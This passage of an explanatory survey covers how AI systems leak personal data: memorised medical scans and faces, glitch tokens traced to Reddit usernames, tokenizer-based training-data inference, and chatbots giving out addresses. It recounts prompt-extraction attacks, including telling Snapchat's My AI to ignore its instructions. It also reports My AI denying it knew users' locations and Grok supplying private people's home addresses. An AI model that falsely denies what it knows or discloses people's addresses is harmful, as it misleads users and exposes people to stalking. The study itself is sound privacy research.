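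Like the ChatGPT figures, these counts come from deliberate extraction, not ordinary use. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that earlier extraction methods relied on aids such as known captions, access to the training data or large-scale filtering.

### Synthetic scans that copied real patients

Privacy rules limit the sharing of medical scans, so some researchers train a generator on real scans and share its output instead, assuming that synthetic scans belong to no patient. If the generator copies its training data, this method exposes the scans it was supposed to protect. Although a copied scan has no name on it, someone with another scan of the same patient might be able to match the two, because anatomy can be as distinctive as a fingerprint.

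Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues (2024), in *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data*, trained diffusion models on four collections of scans and generated as many synthetic scans as there were real ones. To find copies, they used a separate model that could recognise a scan even if it was flipped, rotated or changed in contrast. They kept some real scans out of training to measure how similar a scan could be to the training data without being a copy. They counted a synthetic scan as a copy only if it was more similar to a training scan than 95% of the closest matches among these held-out scans were.

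On average, the models had memorised 37.2% of the training scans, and 68.7% of the synthetic scans were copies. The second figure is higher because a model can copy the same patient many times. The table gives the results for the type of model that radiologists rated best overall.

| Type of scan | Training scans | Training scans memorised | Synthetic scans that were copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart artery CT | 242 | 40.5% | 83.1% |
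| Knee MRI | 904 | 48.2% | 87.4% |
| Brain MRI | 1,000 | 30.8% | 51.0% |
| X-ray | 10,000 | 32.6% | 54.5% |

Some of these are false alarms, but probably not most. The test marked 32.6% of the training X-rays as memorised, but wrongly marked only 5.9% of X-rays not used in training. Two experts examined 50 of the supposed X-ray copies, and each rejected six. They judged most of the others to be copies with small differences, such as a missing blood vessel. Flipping and slightly rotating the X-rays during training reduced the memorised share to 5.6%, about the false-alarm rate.

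In *RELICT-NI*, Aydin, Koch and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion model on 774 head CT scans from 387 patients with bleeding in the brain, generated 50 scans and paired each with the most similar real one. Two senior raters judged 45 of the 50 to be replicas. They found only five replicas among 50 scans from a GAN trained on 1,782 scans of blood vessels in the brain. The GAN was trained on more data and a different kind of scan, so the gap does not show that GANs are safer.

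Other generators seem to copy much less. *Overview of the ImageCLEFmedical 2026 GANs task* (Andrei, Constantin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which teams received 10,000 synthetic lung CT images from a GAN and had to work out which of 2,140 real images had been in its training data. None of the ranked entries did better than chance. Synthetic scans from earlier rounds had contained traces of training data, so the result may be specific to this GAN, and a better method might still succeed. *Diagnostically Meaningful, Privacy-aware Synthetic Chest CT via Class-Conditional Latent Sampling* (2026) describes a diffusion-based generator that filters out results too close to its training data. A search of 38,000 of its synthetic images found no direct copies. Software trained on the synthetic images still detected blood clots in the lungs almost as well as software trained on real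 scans.

### A lookalike or a copy?

Suppose a man finds a generated portrait that looks like him. The generator may have trained on his photographs, or the resemblance may be a coincidence, as it sometimes is between strangers. A face recogniser alone cannot determine which explanation is correct.

Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2024), in *Unveiling Synthetic Faces*, found this problem in six collections of synthetic faces, which developers use to train face recognition without real people's photographs. They used face-recognition software to compare every synthetic face with every photograph in the generator's training data, then inspected the 1,500 closest pairs for each collection. In all six, several observers unanimously agreed that some pairs showed the same person. But the software, set to confuse only one pair of strangers in 10,000, had matched almost every synthetic face to somebody.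 The researchers rejected many of the pairs they inspected, including all those of young children, whom both software and people easily confuse.

Borsukiewicz and colleagues showed how misleading such matches can be. Using face recognisers set to wrongly match one pair of strangers in 1,000, they found matches for nearly all the synthetic faces, even in a collection of 494,000 photographs that some of the generators had never used. They call this *phantom leakage*. The size of the search helps explain it, because at that error rate each synthetic face would match about 494 photographs by chance.

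A better test uses the resemblance between real strangers as a baseline. For each synthetic person, Borsukiewicz and colleagues found the most similar real person, and for each real person, the most similar other real person. Their score is the probability, in per cent, that a randomly chosen synthetic person has a closer match than a randomly chosen real one. A score of 50 means synthetic people are no closer to real people than real people are to each other. Of nine synthetic collections, three scored above 50: IDNet (57.1), SFace2 (68.5) and CemiFace (93.3).

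CemiFace also contained copies of real photographs, five among the 55 images of each synthetic person, which its makers had added and the generator had not memorised. Without these copies, the score for individual pictures fell to 49, but the score for each person's average face was still 89. Therefore, although most of the pictures were new, many of the people they showed were real. Borsukiewicz and colleagues attribute this mainly to the information about real faces that the makers used to steer the generator, so part of the likeness may have come from that information rather than from memorisation.

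Testing whether a generator has copied real faces requires a suitable comparison group. People with the same rare genetic condition often share facial features, so a synthetic patient will resemble real ones even if the generator has copied nobody. In *FaceKit*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a test that allows for this. They trained a generator on photographs of 2,547 patients and held out another 661. They then measured how close the synthetic faces and the held-out patients came to the training photographs of people with the same condition. A synthetic face suggests that the generator has reproduced someone's identity only if it comes closer than held-out patients normally do.

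Researchers need evidence about the whole picture to show that a model has memorised a particular photograph, and a small pixel distance is not always enough. In a test on small images, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues found that nearly all the closest pairs of generated and training images were plain blue skies or green landscapes. They therefore checked whether a generated picture was much closer to its nearest training image than to the next 50. One picture was 0.06 from its nearest training image, but many other training images were about as close, so it was not a copy. A second picture, 0.07 from its nearest training image, was a copy, since almost all the other training images were more than 0.2 away.

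The background and clothing are often better evidence of copying than the face. A lookalike might have the man's jaw and eyes, but would be unlikely to wear the same jacket in front of the same bookcase, lit from the same side. Nothing about his face predicts these details, so they work like the random digits in a canary. The copied X-rays contained similar evidence. Where the original showed only part of the usual area, the image in the copy was often in exactly the same position.

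A model can also learn a real person's face from many pictures and generate a new picture of that person. When Nasr, Hayes and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for a photograph of Barack Obama, the result was unmistakably him, but every training image was more than 0.3 away. Their count of 109 excludes such images, although a private person might object to one as strongly as to a copied photograph.

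### People who recognised themselves

In February 2026 a friend sent Melanie Kieback, a model from Berlin, a fashion advertisement made with AI. She posted it beside her own photographs from 2023 and pointed out that both showed the same freckles, eyebrow shape, eye colour and bump on the nose, as Daily Dot's *This is insane* reports. The outfit was also similar. She did not name the brand, according to TVOvermind's *Model Calls Out Fashion Brand For Plagiarizing Her Likeness With AI Photos*, so outsiders cannot check how it made the picture.

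In Taiwan that July, the brand Life8 used generated images that closely resembled a male model, including his tattoos and eye shape. According to the OECD's *AI-Generated Model Image Sparks Portrait Rights Controversy in Taiwan* (2026), the company apologised, removed the images and began talks with him.

Matching tattoos, or the combination of freckles, nose and outfit, make a chance resemblance unlikely, but they don't show that a generator had memorised either model's photographs, because someone could have uploaded a picture for it to imitate. Day Pitney's *AI Replicas Put Fashion Brands at Risk* (2026) describes a lawsuit in which a New York model alleges that a fashion company used AI to make new images of her from photographs taken under an expired contract. If she is right, the company gave the generator her face and intended the likeness. In the Kieback and Life8 cases, the prompts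 and any uploaded pictures would show whether the same thing happened. If nobody uploaded a picture, and the same generator produced the face again from a text prompt that did not describe it, the likeness would have to come from the generator's weights.

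## Usernames and an internal document that surfaced in model outputs

In mid-January 2023 Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins, researchers on the SERI-MATS training programme, were studying how OpenAI's older language models group related tokens. They kept finding a few odd strings, including "SolidGoldMagikarp", "TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint". Web searches for some of them found nothing substantial, so they asked ChatGPT. They report in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* that ChatGPT could not repeat the strings. It answered "distribute" when asked to repeat "SolidGoldMagikarp", "182" for "TheNitromeFan" and "Followers" for "Smartstocks". An older OpenAI model, davinci-instruct-beta, answered similar requests with evasions, wrong spellings and insults such as "You're a jerk."

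They then asked davinci-instruct-beta to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens it used, and retested the few thousand failures on ChatGPT. This left 374 tokens, of which they considered 133 "truly weird". Many of the other 241 were fragments of familiar words, such as "bsite", which ChatGPT repeated as "website".

ChatGPT's wrong answers revealed nothing about anyone. The strings it failed to repeat did, because several were the usernames of real people.

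### How a username becomes a token

A *tokenizer* is the software that cuts text into tokens and replaces each one with a number before the model receives it. For GPT-2 and GPT-3, "SolidGoldMagikarp" with a space in front was token 43453, so the models received that number instead of the letters.

A program chooses most of these tokens. In the usual method, *byte-pair encoding*, it starts with single bytes, counts which two neighbouring pieces occur together most often in a large collection of text, and joins that pair into a new token. It repeats this process until the vocabulary reaches the planned size. Common words end up as single tokens, as does any username that occurs often enough, while rare words stay in pieces. The pieces formed along the way also stay in the vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary has both "TheNitrome" (token 42089) and "TheNitromeFan" (token 42090).

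*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) explains how a model can end up with undertrained tokens. Developers usually build the tokenizer separately, from a smaller collection of text than the one they use to train the model. A string that is frequent in the first collection but almost absent from the second gets a token that the model hardly ever sees during training.

For each token, the weights include a list of numbers called an *embedding*, which training adjusts as the token appears in different sentences. If a token never appears, its embedding stays near its starting value or shrinks towards zero, so the model learns nothing about what the token means. Training also lowers the score of tokens that are never the correct next one, so the model almost never writes them. When asked to repeat such a token, the model can't recognise it and is very likely to produce something else,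 such as "distribute". Such tokens are now known as *glitch tokens*.

Rumbelow and Watkins offered the mismatch between the tokenizer's and the model's training collections only as a "possible, partial explanation", and OpenAI mentions no separate collection for the tokenizer in its account of GPT-2. Land and Bartolo's results support this explanation for other models. GPT-NeoX 20B and OLMo 7B use essentially the same tokenizer, built from the Pile. GPT-NeoX was also trained on the Pile, and only 10 of its 993 most suspicious tokens failed a repetition test. OLMo was trained on a different collection, and 178 of its tokens failed. "SolidGoldMagikarp" failed in GPT-J, which uses GPT-2's tokenizer, but was not among the confirmed failures in GPT-2.

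Rarity does not explain every glitch token. *Glitch Token Catalog* describes a search of OpenWebText, a recreation of GPT-2's training data in 20,610 files. Most known glitch tokens were rare there, but one, a full stop followed by an opening square bracket, was in 20,604 of the files. The post suggests that a model may also learn to ignore a token that does little to help predict what comes next. The search also found that the token "@#&" was unevenly spread across the 25 files that contained it, with more than 3,000 copies in one file that contained code for a Minecraft add-on.

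### The counting forum

Anyone can search a model's vocabulary if the developer publishes it, as OpenAI did for GPT-2. In a follow-up post, *SolidGoldMagikarp III*, Rumbelow and Watkins traced the strings to their sources. "SolidGoldMagikarp", "Adinida", "Smartstocks" and "davidjl" came from the usernames of prolific members of r/counting, a Reddit forum where people take turns posting the next whole number. The forum listed its most active members in a "Hall of Counters". One of them, davidjl123, had made 163,477 posts there, according to Willison's *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"* (2023). A forum thread prints the poster's name beside every post, so a name can appear there far more often than it usually does in ordinary writing.

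Other tokens came from the software behind online shops and from computer games such as Kerbal Space Program and Puzzle & Dragons. "petertodd" and "gmaxwell" are the usernames of Bitcoin developers Peter Todd and Greg Maxwell. In the comments on the original post, Maxwell offered a guess about how the names became tokens, but other readers disputed it, and nobody has established the reason.

The usernames were already public, so this exposed little about their owners, but it showed that a few people's hobby had affected the vocabulary of widely used commercial models. The effects persisted after OpenAI's apparent fix to ChatGPT in February 2023. That June, Willison noted that GPT-4 still read "davidjl" as "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL".

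Glitch tokens remain common. By its own criterion, *GlitchPatch* (2026) classified 11.86% to 19.50% of each tested model's vocabulary as glitch tokens. Two versions of Llama 3.1 share a vocabulary, but the rate was 17.17% in the smaller and 12.38% in the larger, so the vocabulary alone does not determine which tokens are glitch tokens.

### What newer vocabularies reveal

Researchers have since used vocabularies to investigate training data that companies keep secret. In *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues examined the vocabulary that OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o and later used for GPT-5. It has more than 1,600 tokens of at least three Chinese characters. An expert panel classified 13.2% of these as adult content and 27.7% as online gambling. GPT-4o correctly repeated 54.2% of the tokens that the panel considered polluted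 and 96.0% of normal Chinese tokens. GPT-4 Turbo, whose older vocabulary contains none of the polluted tokens, repeated all the same phrases correctly.

The researchers also estimated how often each string occurred in the training data. In most languages, a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, so the 1,000th most common word occurs about ten times as often as the 10,000th. Byte-pair encoding adds frequent strings earlier, so a token's number is a rough guide to its rank. The researchers built tokenizers from open collections, measured how frequency fell as the token number rose, and applied that relationship to GPT-4o's tokens. One of those tokens is the name of a Japanese pornographic actress. They estimate that web pages related to her made up about 0.5% of GPT-4o's Chinese training data. OpenAI has not published that data, so they validated the method on open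 collections such as C4 and the Pile. They also added polluted text to open collections to see whether the resulting tokenizer would produce the same tokens as GPT-4o's.

Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) describe a more precise version of the method in *Can Released LLM Vocabularies Support Token-Level Estimation of Hidden Corpora?* Tokens with similar numbers can differ widely in frequency, so the researchers fitted several trend lines instead of one and weighted them by how many known tokens lay nearby. On SmolLM, an open model whose training text is public, the estimates had a mean relative error of about 5.7%. Outsiders cannot run the same check on ChatGPT, Qwen or DeepSeek, because the training text for those models is not public.

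A tokenizer's vocabulary may show whether a developer used a particular collection of text. Suppose a string needs 1,000 occurrences to become a token, and a forum's nickname for one of its members occurs 900 times on the forum and 300 times elsewhere. The nickname becomes a token only if the developer included the forum. A common word would become a token either way, so only rare tokens are useful evidence. Jain, Upman and Gowda (2026) derive this from a simplified model of byte-pair encoding in *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales*. Their test measures how much of a collection the tokenizer encodes with rare tokens, then compares the result with those for tokenizers they built from similar text without the collection.

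Larger vocabularies contain more rare tokens and reveal more about their training data. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the vocabularies of OpenAI's recent models and DeepSeek-R1 also contain tokens distinctive enough for this kind of test. Developers can delete infrequent tokens, but the tokenizer then compresses text less well. Jain and colleagues found that at the vocabulary sizes of commercial models, the test still did better than chance against every defence they tried.

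These methods reveal what was in the tokenizer's text, which may differ from the model's training data, as the glitch tokens suggest, so the model has to be tested separately. *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* describes a September 2025 test that used gpt-oss, whose weights OpenAI had released. OpenAI's *gpt-oss* describes the model's training data only as trillions of tokens of text with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge. The test used 50 Chinese tokens with unusually large embeddings and asked several models, including GPT-5, to translate each one four times. GPT-5 translated some correctly every time, including phrases from adult websites, and never translated others correctly. A model that receives only a token's number can't work out its meaning from the characters, so a reliable translation suggests that the token appeared in its training data. One reader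 objected that embedding size reflects many factors besides training. This weakens the case for choosing tokens by embedding size, but not the translation test.

Researchers can also search a model's weights without prompting the model. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026) analysed the weights that score possible next tokens and found a known Chinese glitch token in gpt-oss-120b. In Google's Gemma 2 2B, the most closely related group of tokens contained old spellings with the long *s*, which printers stopped using around 1800. Miyashita concludes that Google had trained Gemma on many digitised old documents.

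### The document recovered from Claude

In late November 2025, on the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, a user named Richard Weiss was trying to extract its hidden instructions. Several answers included a section called "soul_overview". *Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document* (Willison, 2025) quotes Weiss's account. Weiss knew that Claude models since Claude 4 had invented sections of their instructions, so he thought this might be another hallucination, but the section seemed unusually specific. He regenerated the response ten times, and the only difference he saw was one missing parenthetical.

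The text Weiss eventually recovered was about 14,000 tokens long. It described Anthropic's mission and the values the company wanted Claude to have, and called Anthropic's decision to build a potentially dangerous technology "a calculated bet". It also told Claude to be sceptical of claimed permissions in automated messages. Weiss concluded that Anthropic had used the document to train the model's personality rather than putting it in the hidden instructions.

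The length of the published instructions supports him. Willison (2026) reports in *Claude's new constitution* that the document Anthropic later released is over 35,000 tokens long, more than ten times the length of the published instructions for Opus 4.5. Those instructions must therefore be around 3,500 tokens or less, about a quarter of what Weiss recovered. But Anthropic does not publish every version of its instructions, so this cannot rule out a longer one.

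Willison saw the text before 2 December but did not report on it because nobody had confirmed it. Amanda Askell, whom Gizmodo's *Anthropic Accidentally Gives the World a Peek Into Its Model's 'Soul'* describes as a philosopher on Anthropic's technical staff, then confirmed that it was "based on a real document". She wrote that Anthropic had trained Claude on the document, including through supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples chosen by its developer. She added that the extracted versions were not always completely accurate but that most were "pretty faithful". Anthropic staff had called the document the "soul doc", she wrote, and Claude had evidently picked up the name.

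The section title was therefore evidence too. A model inventing company guidelines might well write about safety and honesty, since Anthropic discusses both in public, but it would be much less likely to produce a nickname used inside the company. Outsiders could not have recognised this clue before Askell explained it.

### Does agreement between runs show that a text is real?

In both episodes, people noticed an odd output, repeated the request and looked for a source outside the model. Weiss also treated the agreement between answers as evidence in itself. His reasoning can be set out as follows:

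1. When a model invents a text, the details vary from one run to the next.
2. Claude produced almost exactly the same text ten times.
3. Claude was therefore not inventing it, but drawing on something fixed, either its context or its weights.
4. The text was not in its context.
5. Claude had therefore memorised it from a real document.

A model's wrong answers are often consistent across attempts. ChatGPT repeatedly answered "distribute" to "SolidGoldMagikarp", and a chatbot can give different users the same wrong phone number. With greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, ten identical answers are little better evidence of accuracy than one.

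Agreement among outputs may also come from a mistaken association in the weights rather than a memorised document. ChatGPT consistently described "Leilan", another glitch token, as a moon goddess. Rumbelow and Watkins traced the name to a fire-dragon character in Puzzle & Dragons. They suggest that the model may have confused her with the goddess Ishtar because of an archaeological site called Tell Leilan, though they did not test this.

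Weiss's case was stronger because his text was long. Suppose a model samples its answers, and at each token a second run has a 99% chance of making the same choice as the first. A one-word answer will nearly always repeat, but a 1,000-token passage will repeat exactly only about once in 23,000 tries. Near-perfect agreement over a long passage therefore means that the model gives nearly every word a probability close to 100%. The most likely reason is memorisation, unless the text is highly formulaic or the software uses greedy decoding.

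The ten runs were also not fully independent. Weiss regenerated one response, so every attempt followed the same conversation, and anything in it that pushed Claude towards a particular invention would have done so each time. New conversations with differently worded requests would have been a better test, because if they had produced the same sentences word for word, the wording of his first request could not have been the cause.

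An output can also have a real source when the model's answers disagree. GPT-4 gave at least three versions of "davidjl", a real token that probably came from Reddit. Some glitch tokens made davinci-instruct-beta vary its answers even under greedy decoding. Rumbelow and Watkins suspect that the model gave several answers nearly equal probabilities, so that tiny rounding errors determined which one it produced.

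Evidence beyond the models' outputs settled both cases. Anyone could check the usernames by comparing the published vocabulary with the forum's list of members, and Land and Bartolo later tested the explanation for the strange behaviour on models with known training data. Researchers who extracted text from ChatGPT could also search for it on the web. Nobody outside Anthropic had a copy of the Claude document, so only the company could confirm it.

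Askell confirmed that the document existed and that Anthropic had trained Claude on it, but not that every sentence Weiss recovered was accurate. Comparing the recovered text with the constitution Anthropic published in January 2026 can't fully settle its accuracy, because the constitution is more than twice as long and Askell had said in December that the company was still revising the document. A sentence that appears in both is almost certainly genuine, but one that appears only in Weiss's version could be a mistake by Claude or a passage that Anthropic later cut.

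## Personal details taken from the account, the device or a web search

To show that Claude had memorised Anthropic's document, Weiss had to rule out that the text was in the model's context. In other cases, the real detail came from the user's account, the device or a web search rather than from the model's weights.

Products give models many details that users neither type nor see. Snapchat's chatbot received the user's city and the local time. Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, gives the model the email address of the logged-in account, as Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues explain in *User awareness in frontier models* (2026). The model may also find the user's name in a folder name, in notes saved from earlier sessions, or in the settings of Git, a program that records who changed which piece of code. Designers intend the model to use such details to make the product more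 helpful, but not to show them to a stranger or deny having them.

### Account and device data

In July 2016 people using SwiftKey, a phone keyboard that predicts the next word, began to see suggestions based on strangers' typing. SwiftKey kept a profile of each person's frequent words and phrases, and stored a copy online so that a new phone could make the same suggestions. MacSurfer's *SwiftKey app leaked users' email addresses and phone numbers to strangers* describes a user in the legal profession who received an email from a woman they did not know, whose new phone was suggesting the user's personal and work email addresses. She typed each letter of the alphabet and passed on the suggestions, which included the names of the user's friends and the addresses of private servers at work. When she typed a zero, the keyboard suggested the phone number of someone the user had recently called.

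The woman asked whether the user had bought and returned a phone of that model, which would have explained the addresses. The actual cause was a syncing fault that connected keyboards to the wrong accounts, according to Android Authority's *SwiftKey update fixes privacy-threatening account error*. Another user, who had never typed German, received German suggestions and a stranger's email address, according to The Register's *No need to panic, says SwiftKey, as email addresses, phone numbers appear* (2016). Receiving another person's whole profile would explain the German suggestions, since a single memorised address would not have changed the language.

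SwiftKey switched off the syncing of profiles and removed email addresses from its predictions. It told customers that the fault "did not pose a security issue" and, in the blog post quoted by Sophos News (2016), described the appearance of email addresses as rare. A later update restored syncing. The company called each profile a "language model", so in a sense the keyboard had memorised the addresses. It was designed to do this for their owner, but the syncing service then sent them to somebody else. The fix was to connect each keyboard to the right account.

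Snapchat's chatbot, My AI, revealed users' locations to the users themselves but denied having that information. In April 2023 Snap, Snapchat's owner, announced that it would offer My AI to all 750 million of the app's monthly users. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's models. Kahn and Robison (2023), in *Snap's 'My AI' chatbot tells users it doesn't know their location*, report that David An, a software developer and mathematics student, obtained its hidden instructions by telling it to ignore them and then asking for the first few lines. The instructions included the user's city and told the model not to mention it "unless it's particularly relevant to the dialogue".

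Whenever An asked My AI if it knew his location, it answered that it had no access to this information. Another user posted screenshots in which it repeated this denial and then gave the exact location of the nearest McDonald's. Kahn and Robison got similar results themselves.

An's evidence had the same weakness as Weiss's, because a chatbot asked for its hidden instructions may invent them. But the McDonald's answer required a location, and Snap soon confirmed that My AI could use one. Snap's *An Explainer* (2023) states that the chatbot could access a user's location only if the user had already shared it with Snapchat, and could then combine it with nearby places from Snapchat's map. After a user stopped sharing, the change might take a little time to reach My AI.

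Kahn and Robison write that Snap seemed to have instructed the chatbot to deny having access to the user's location. But the instruction they quote covers only when the model should bring up the location, not how it should answer a direct question. The denial may have come from the model's general training, since "I do not have access to your location" is a correct answer for many chatbots.

The Rabbit R1, a handheld AI assistant from 2024, told a reviewer for Android Authority that it did not have the reviewer's exact location, yet it correctly placed the reviewer in Baltimore. Its statement could still be true, since an internet address can reveal a city without revealing the street. In an unconfirmed account from the same year, an R1 called a user's true location a random example. If it did, the explanation was almost certainly wrong, because a random choice from 300 large cities would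 be right only about once in 300 tries.

*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent case, from tests of whether models could name the writer of an unsigned text. In an early run, Claude Code was given a text written by the owner of the account it was running on, and it quoted the owner's email address when it attributed the text. A reader who saw only the name might have thought the model had recognised the person's style. The researchers then ran nearly all their tests through a direct connection to the models that carried no account details, because a correct name would otherwise have been weak evidence that a model could identify a writer from the text.

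The email address can also lead the model to facts in its weights. Zhong and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a user's name, email address and profession, and asked what it knew about the person. For famous users, it recalled specific public achievements 61% to 71% of the time. These answers required both the name in the context and the facts learned in training.

### Why a model's explanation of its sources is weak evidence

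People surprised by a correct detail often ask the chatbot how it knew. The chatbot produces its explanation the same way as any other answer, by predicting likely words. Mhairi Aitken, an AI ethics researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, told Kahn and Robison that My AI could not be lying, because lying requires intent. By the same reasoning, an admission such as "I found this in your account settings" may be only a plausible sentence.

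A model has particular difficulty identifying the source of facts it has memorised. Training adjusts the weights without recording which document caused which change, so the model can't look up where it learned a phone number. If the number is in its context, the model can point to the passage, but it won't necessarily do so.

Snap responded to the complaints by updating My AI to make clear when it was aware of a user's location and when it wasn't. Snap describes this as a change to what users are told, and mentions no change to what the chatbot can access. The new answers may well be more accurate, but they depend on the company's choices as much as the old ones did.

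Zhong and colleagues measured how often a model mentions personal details that affect its answers. They created profiles for 280 real and invented users: 70 well-known people in AI, 70 unknown people with the same employers, 70 other celebrities and 70 ordinary Americans. They gave Claude tasks unrelated to who was asking, such as grading an answer or responding to a request that might be harmful.

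Claude was 7.3 percentage points less likely to treat requests as suspicious when they came from Amanda Askell, the Anthropic philosopher who confirmed the Claude document, than when they came from ordinary users. For Emily Bender, another well-known person in AI, suspicion rose by 14 points. These effects were unusually large, and the average effects for well-known people in AI were small. For example, when Claude predicted its own behaviour, its stated confidence was only 1.4 points lower with them than with ordinary users.

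The researchers also had another model read the reasoning that Claude wrote before answering. It found an explicit mention of the user's identity in 118 of 14,066 trials (0.84%). Only summaries of the reasoning were available, so some mentions may have been lost. When Askell was the user, GLM-4.6 mentioned the user in 64% of its reasoning texts, while the latest GPT and Claude models did so in less than 3%, although their answers still changed. The absence of an account detail from a model's reasoning is therefore poor evidence that the detail had no effect.

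Models may have some real insight into their own workings. Nobody can distinguish genuine introspection from invention through conversation alone, so *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* tested models by inserting the numerical pattern for a known concept into their calculations and checking whether they reported it. In some situations, models noticed the concept and named it correctly. They also showed some ability to distinguish their earlier internal states from text they had been given. That ability is related to telling a remembered fact from a supplied one, but it does not help a user who sees only the chatbot's answer.

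Better evidence comes from reading what the model receives. Zhong and colleagues passed Claude Code's messages through a program between the tool and the model, and saw the email address in the text. Someone using My AI on a phone would have had to experiment instead, by withdrawing permission to use the location, waiting for the change to take effect, and asking for the nearest McDonald's again. If the chatbot could no longer answer, the location had probably come from Snapchat.

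### How a search result becomes part of an answer

When a chatbot searches the web, the model turns the user's question into a search query, such as a person's name followed by "address". A search engine returns a list of pages. The product fetches some of them, selects passages that seem relevant, and adds these to the model's context, often with the title and link of each page. The model then uses the passages to write its answer.

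A model can output a person's details even if its weights contain nothing about that person. If a phone number is in a passage the model has just received, it only has to copy the digits, which today's models do very reliably. But if the passages concern several people with the same name, the model may copy a real address that belongs to the wrong person.

In December 2025 the news site Futurism tested how readily Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, would give out home addresses. Harrison Dupré, in *Elon Musk's Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People*, describes prompts as short as a name and the word "address". (Doxxing means publishing someone's personal details without consent.) Futurism entered the names of 33 people who were not public figures into the free web version. Grok immediately gave the correct current home address for ten of them, a former home address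 for seven and a correct work address for four. In a dozen cases it returned details of other people, often with similar names. It refused once. (These figures add up to 34, so at least one case must fall into two groups.)

Grok often added unrequested details, including phone numbers, email addresses and the names and addresses of relatives. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude declined similar requests. xAI's terms of service prohibit using Grok to violate a person's privacy, so these answers fall outside its intended use. However, the company's published description of the model does not list requests for personal information among the harmful requests it should reject. xAI did not respond to Futurism's questions.

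Ten out of 33 is 30%, but this can't be used as an estimate for the whole population because the sample is small and Futurism does not explain how it chose the names. Someone who has owned a house for 20 years is probably easier to find than a student who moves every September.

At least some of the addresses came from a web search. Sherman (2026), in *Dear Chatbots*, points out that Futurism's screenshots show a data broker, a company that collects and sells personal information, credited as a source. A named web page is better evidence than a chatbot's explanation of how it knew an address, because a reader can open the page and check for the address. Where an answer named no source, the origin of the address is unknown. Former addresses could have come from old training data or from a broker's outdated page. Repeating the 33 requests with web search off would have shown how many addresses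 Grok could produce from its weights alone.

Sherman asked four other chatbots, "can you provide me with someone's home address?" ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI all refused. Because he didn't name anyone, this tested whether they would agree to help, not whether they would give out a particular person's address. When Sherman asked where else he could find an address, Gemini named four people-search websites, including Spokeo and TruePeopleSearch. ChatGPT described such services and named some only when he asked for a list.

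The differences between chatbots do not seem stable. In *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number*, the journalist Matt Novak (2026) describes asking five of them for his own phone number in May 2026. This time Grok refused, even when he said it was a matter of life and death. Claude and Perplexity also refused, although Perplexity gave his username on Signal, a messaging app. Gemini withheld the number but offered two email addresses that he had made public. ChatGPT gave him a phone number and a home address that had been his for years before he moved to Australia. When he asked for another number for a Matt Novak in California, it gave the number of a different man with that name.

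Novak tested only his own details, and he is a journalist with many published contact details, so his results don't show that ChatGPT had become less careful than Grok in general. Grok's reply also noted that he was asking about himself, which no other chatbot's reply did. Grok may have received his name from his account or inferred from the conversation that he was asking about himself.

Novak thinks ChatGPT took his old details from a PDF of a records request he sent to the Federal Trade Commission in 2016. The chatbot appeared to be searching the web, which supports this. But a ten-year-old document could also have been in the training data, and a model that has memorized a number may still search for a page to support it. The number's presence in the PDF therefore shows only that the PDF could have been the source.

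The same uncertainty affects two cases from the University of Washington, where Yael Eiger, Meira Gilbert and Anna-Maria Gueorguieva are studying how people can use chatbots to find personal information. Gemini gave out a colleague's phone number, and ChatGPT gave out a professor's address. *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out People's Real Phone Numbers* (2026), from the university's Security and Privacy Research Lab, confirms that the research is under way and that MIT Technology Review covered it, but gives no prompts or settings. Neither output shows on its own whether the chatbot had memorised the detail or found it through a search. Both are plausible, because university staff's contact details often stay online for years.

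### Does repeating a public fact reveal anything?

A chatbot can find an address on the open web without breaking into any system. Harrison Dupré acknowledges the argument that Grok merely sifts through information already online, in databases that generally do not violate US federal privacy law. Novak recalls that every American city once distributed a phone book listing most residents' names, numbers and addresses, and that people considered this normal. On this view, a fact is either public or private, and repeating a public one reveals nothing.

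The opposing argument is that public facts differ in how hard they are to find. *Practical obscurity* is the protection a fact has because finding it takes time, effort or local knowledge, even if no rule keeps it secret. The phrase comes from the 1989 US Supreme Court decision *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press*. The Court held that the FBI could withhold its summary of a man's criminal record, even though courthouses and police stations might hold the individual entries as public records.

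Sherman makes a similar comparison between a paper record and a data broker's page. To find an address in a filing cabinet, someone must know roughly where the person lives, visit a government building and request the record, whereas a broker's page requires little more than a name. Suppose the paper search takes three hours and a chatbot takes ten seconds. Finding 1,000 people would take 3,000 hours on paper and less than three with the chatbot. The records are public either way, but only the chatbot is practical for someone with a long list of targets, or for an angry person who would have given up partway through a paper search.

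This argument is weaker if the information was already easy to find. Data brokers put addresses online long before chatbots existed, and Sherman holds them responsible for that. A chatbot that repeats the first result of a web search saves the user a few seconds. Harrison Dupré replies that the brokers' databases are crowded and hard to interpret, and that Grok was very efficient at comparing them with social media profiles, employers' websites and school records. If so, Grok made the information easier to find than the brokers had.

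Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, offers a different test, *contextual integrity*, which holds that the norms of the setting where information was shared still apply when it is passed on. Whether passing on a fact is appropriate depends on whom it concerns, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of fact it is, and the terms on which it was shared. A patient expects a doctor to send a diagnosis to a specialist but not to the patient's employer, however easily the employer could have found it.

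The bicycle-shop example shows where the two tests give different results. The woman in it once posted her number on a forum to sell a cargo bike. The table applies each test to four requests that a chatbot might answer with that number.

| Request and source | "Already public" | Practical obscurity | Contextual integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
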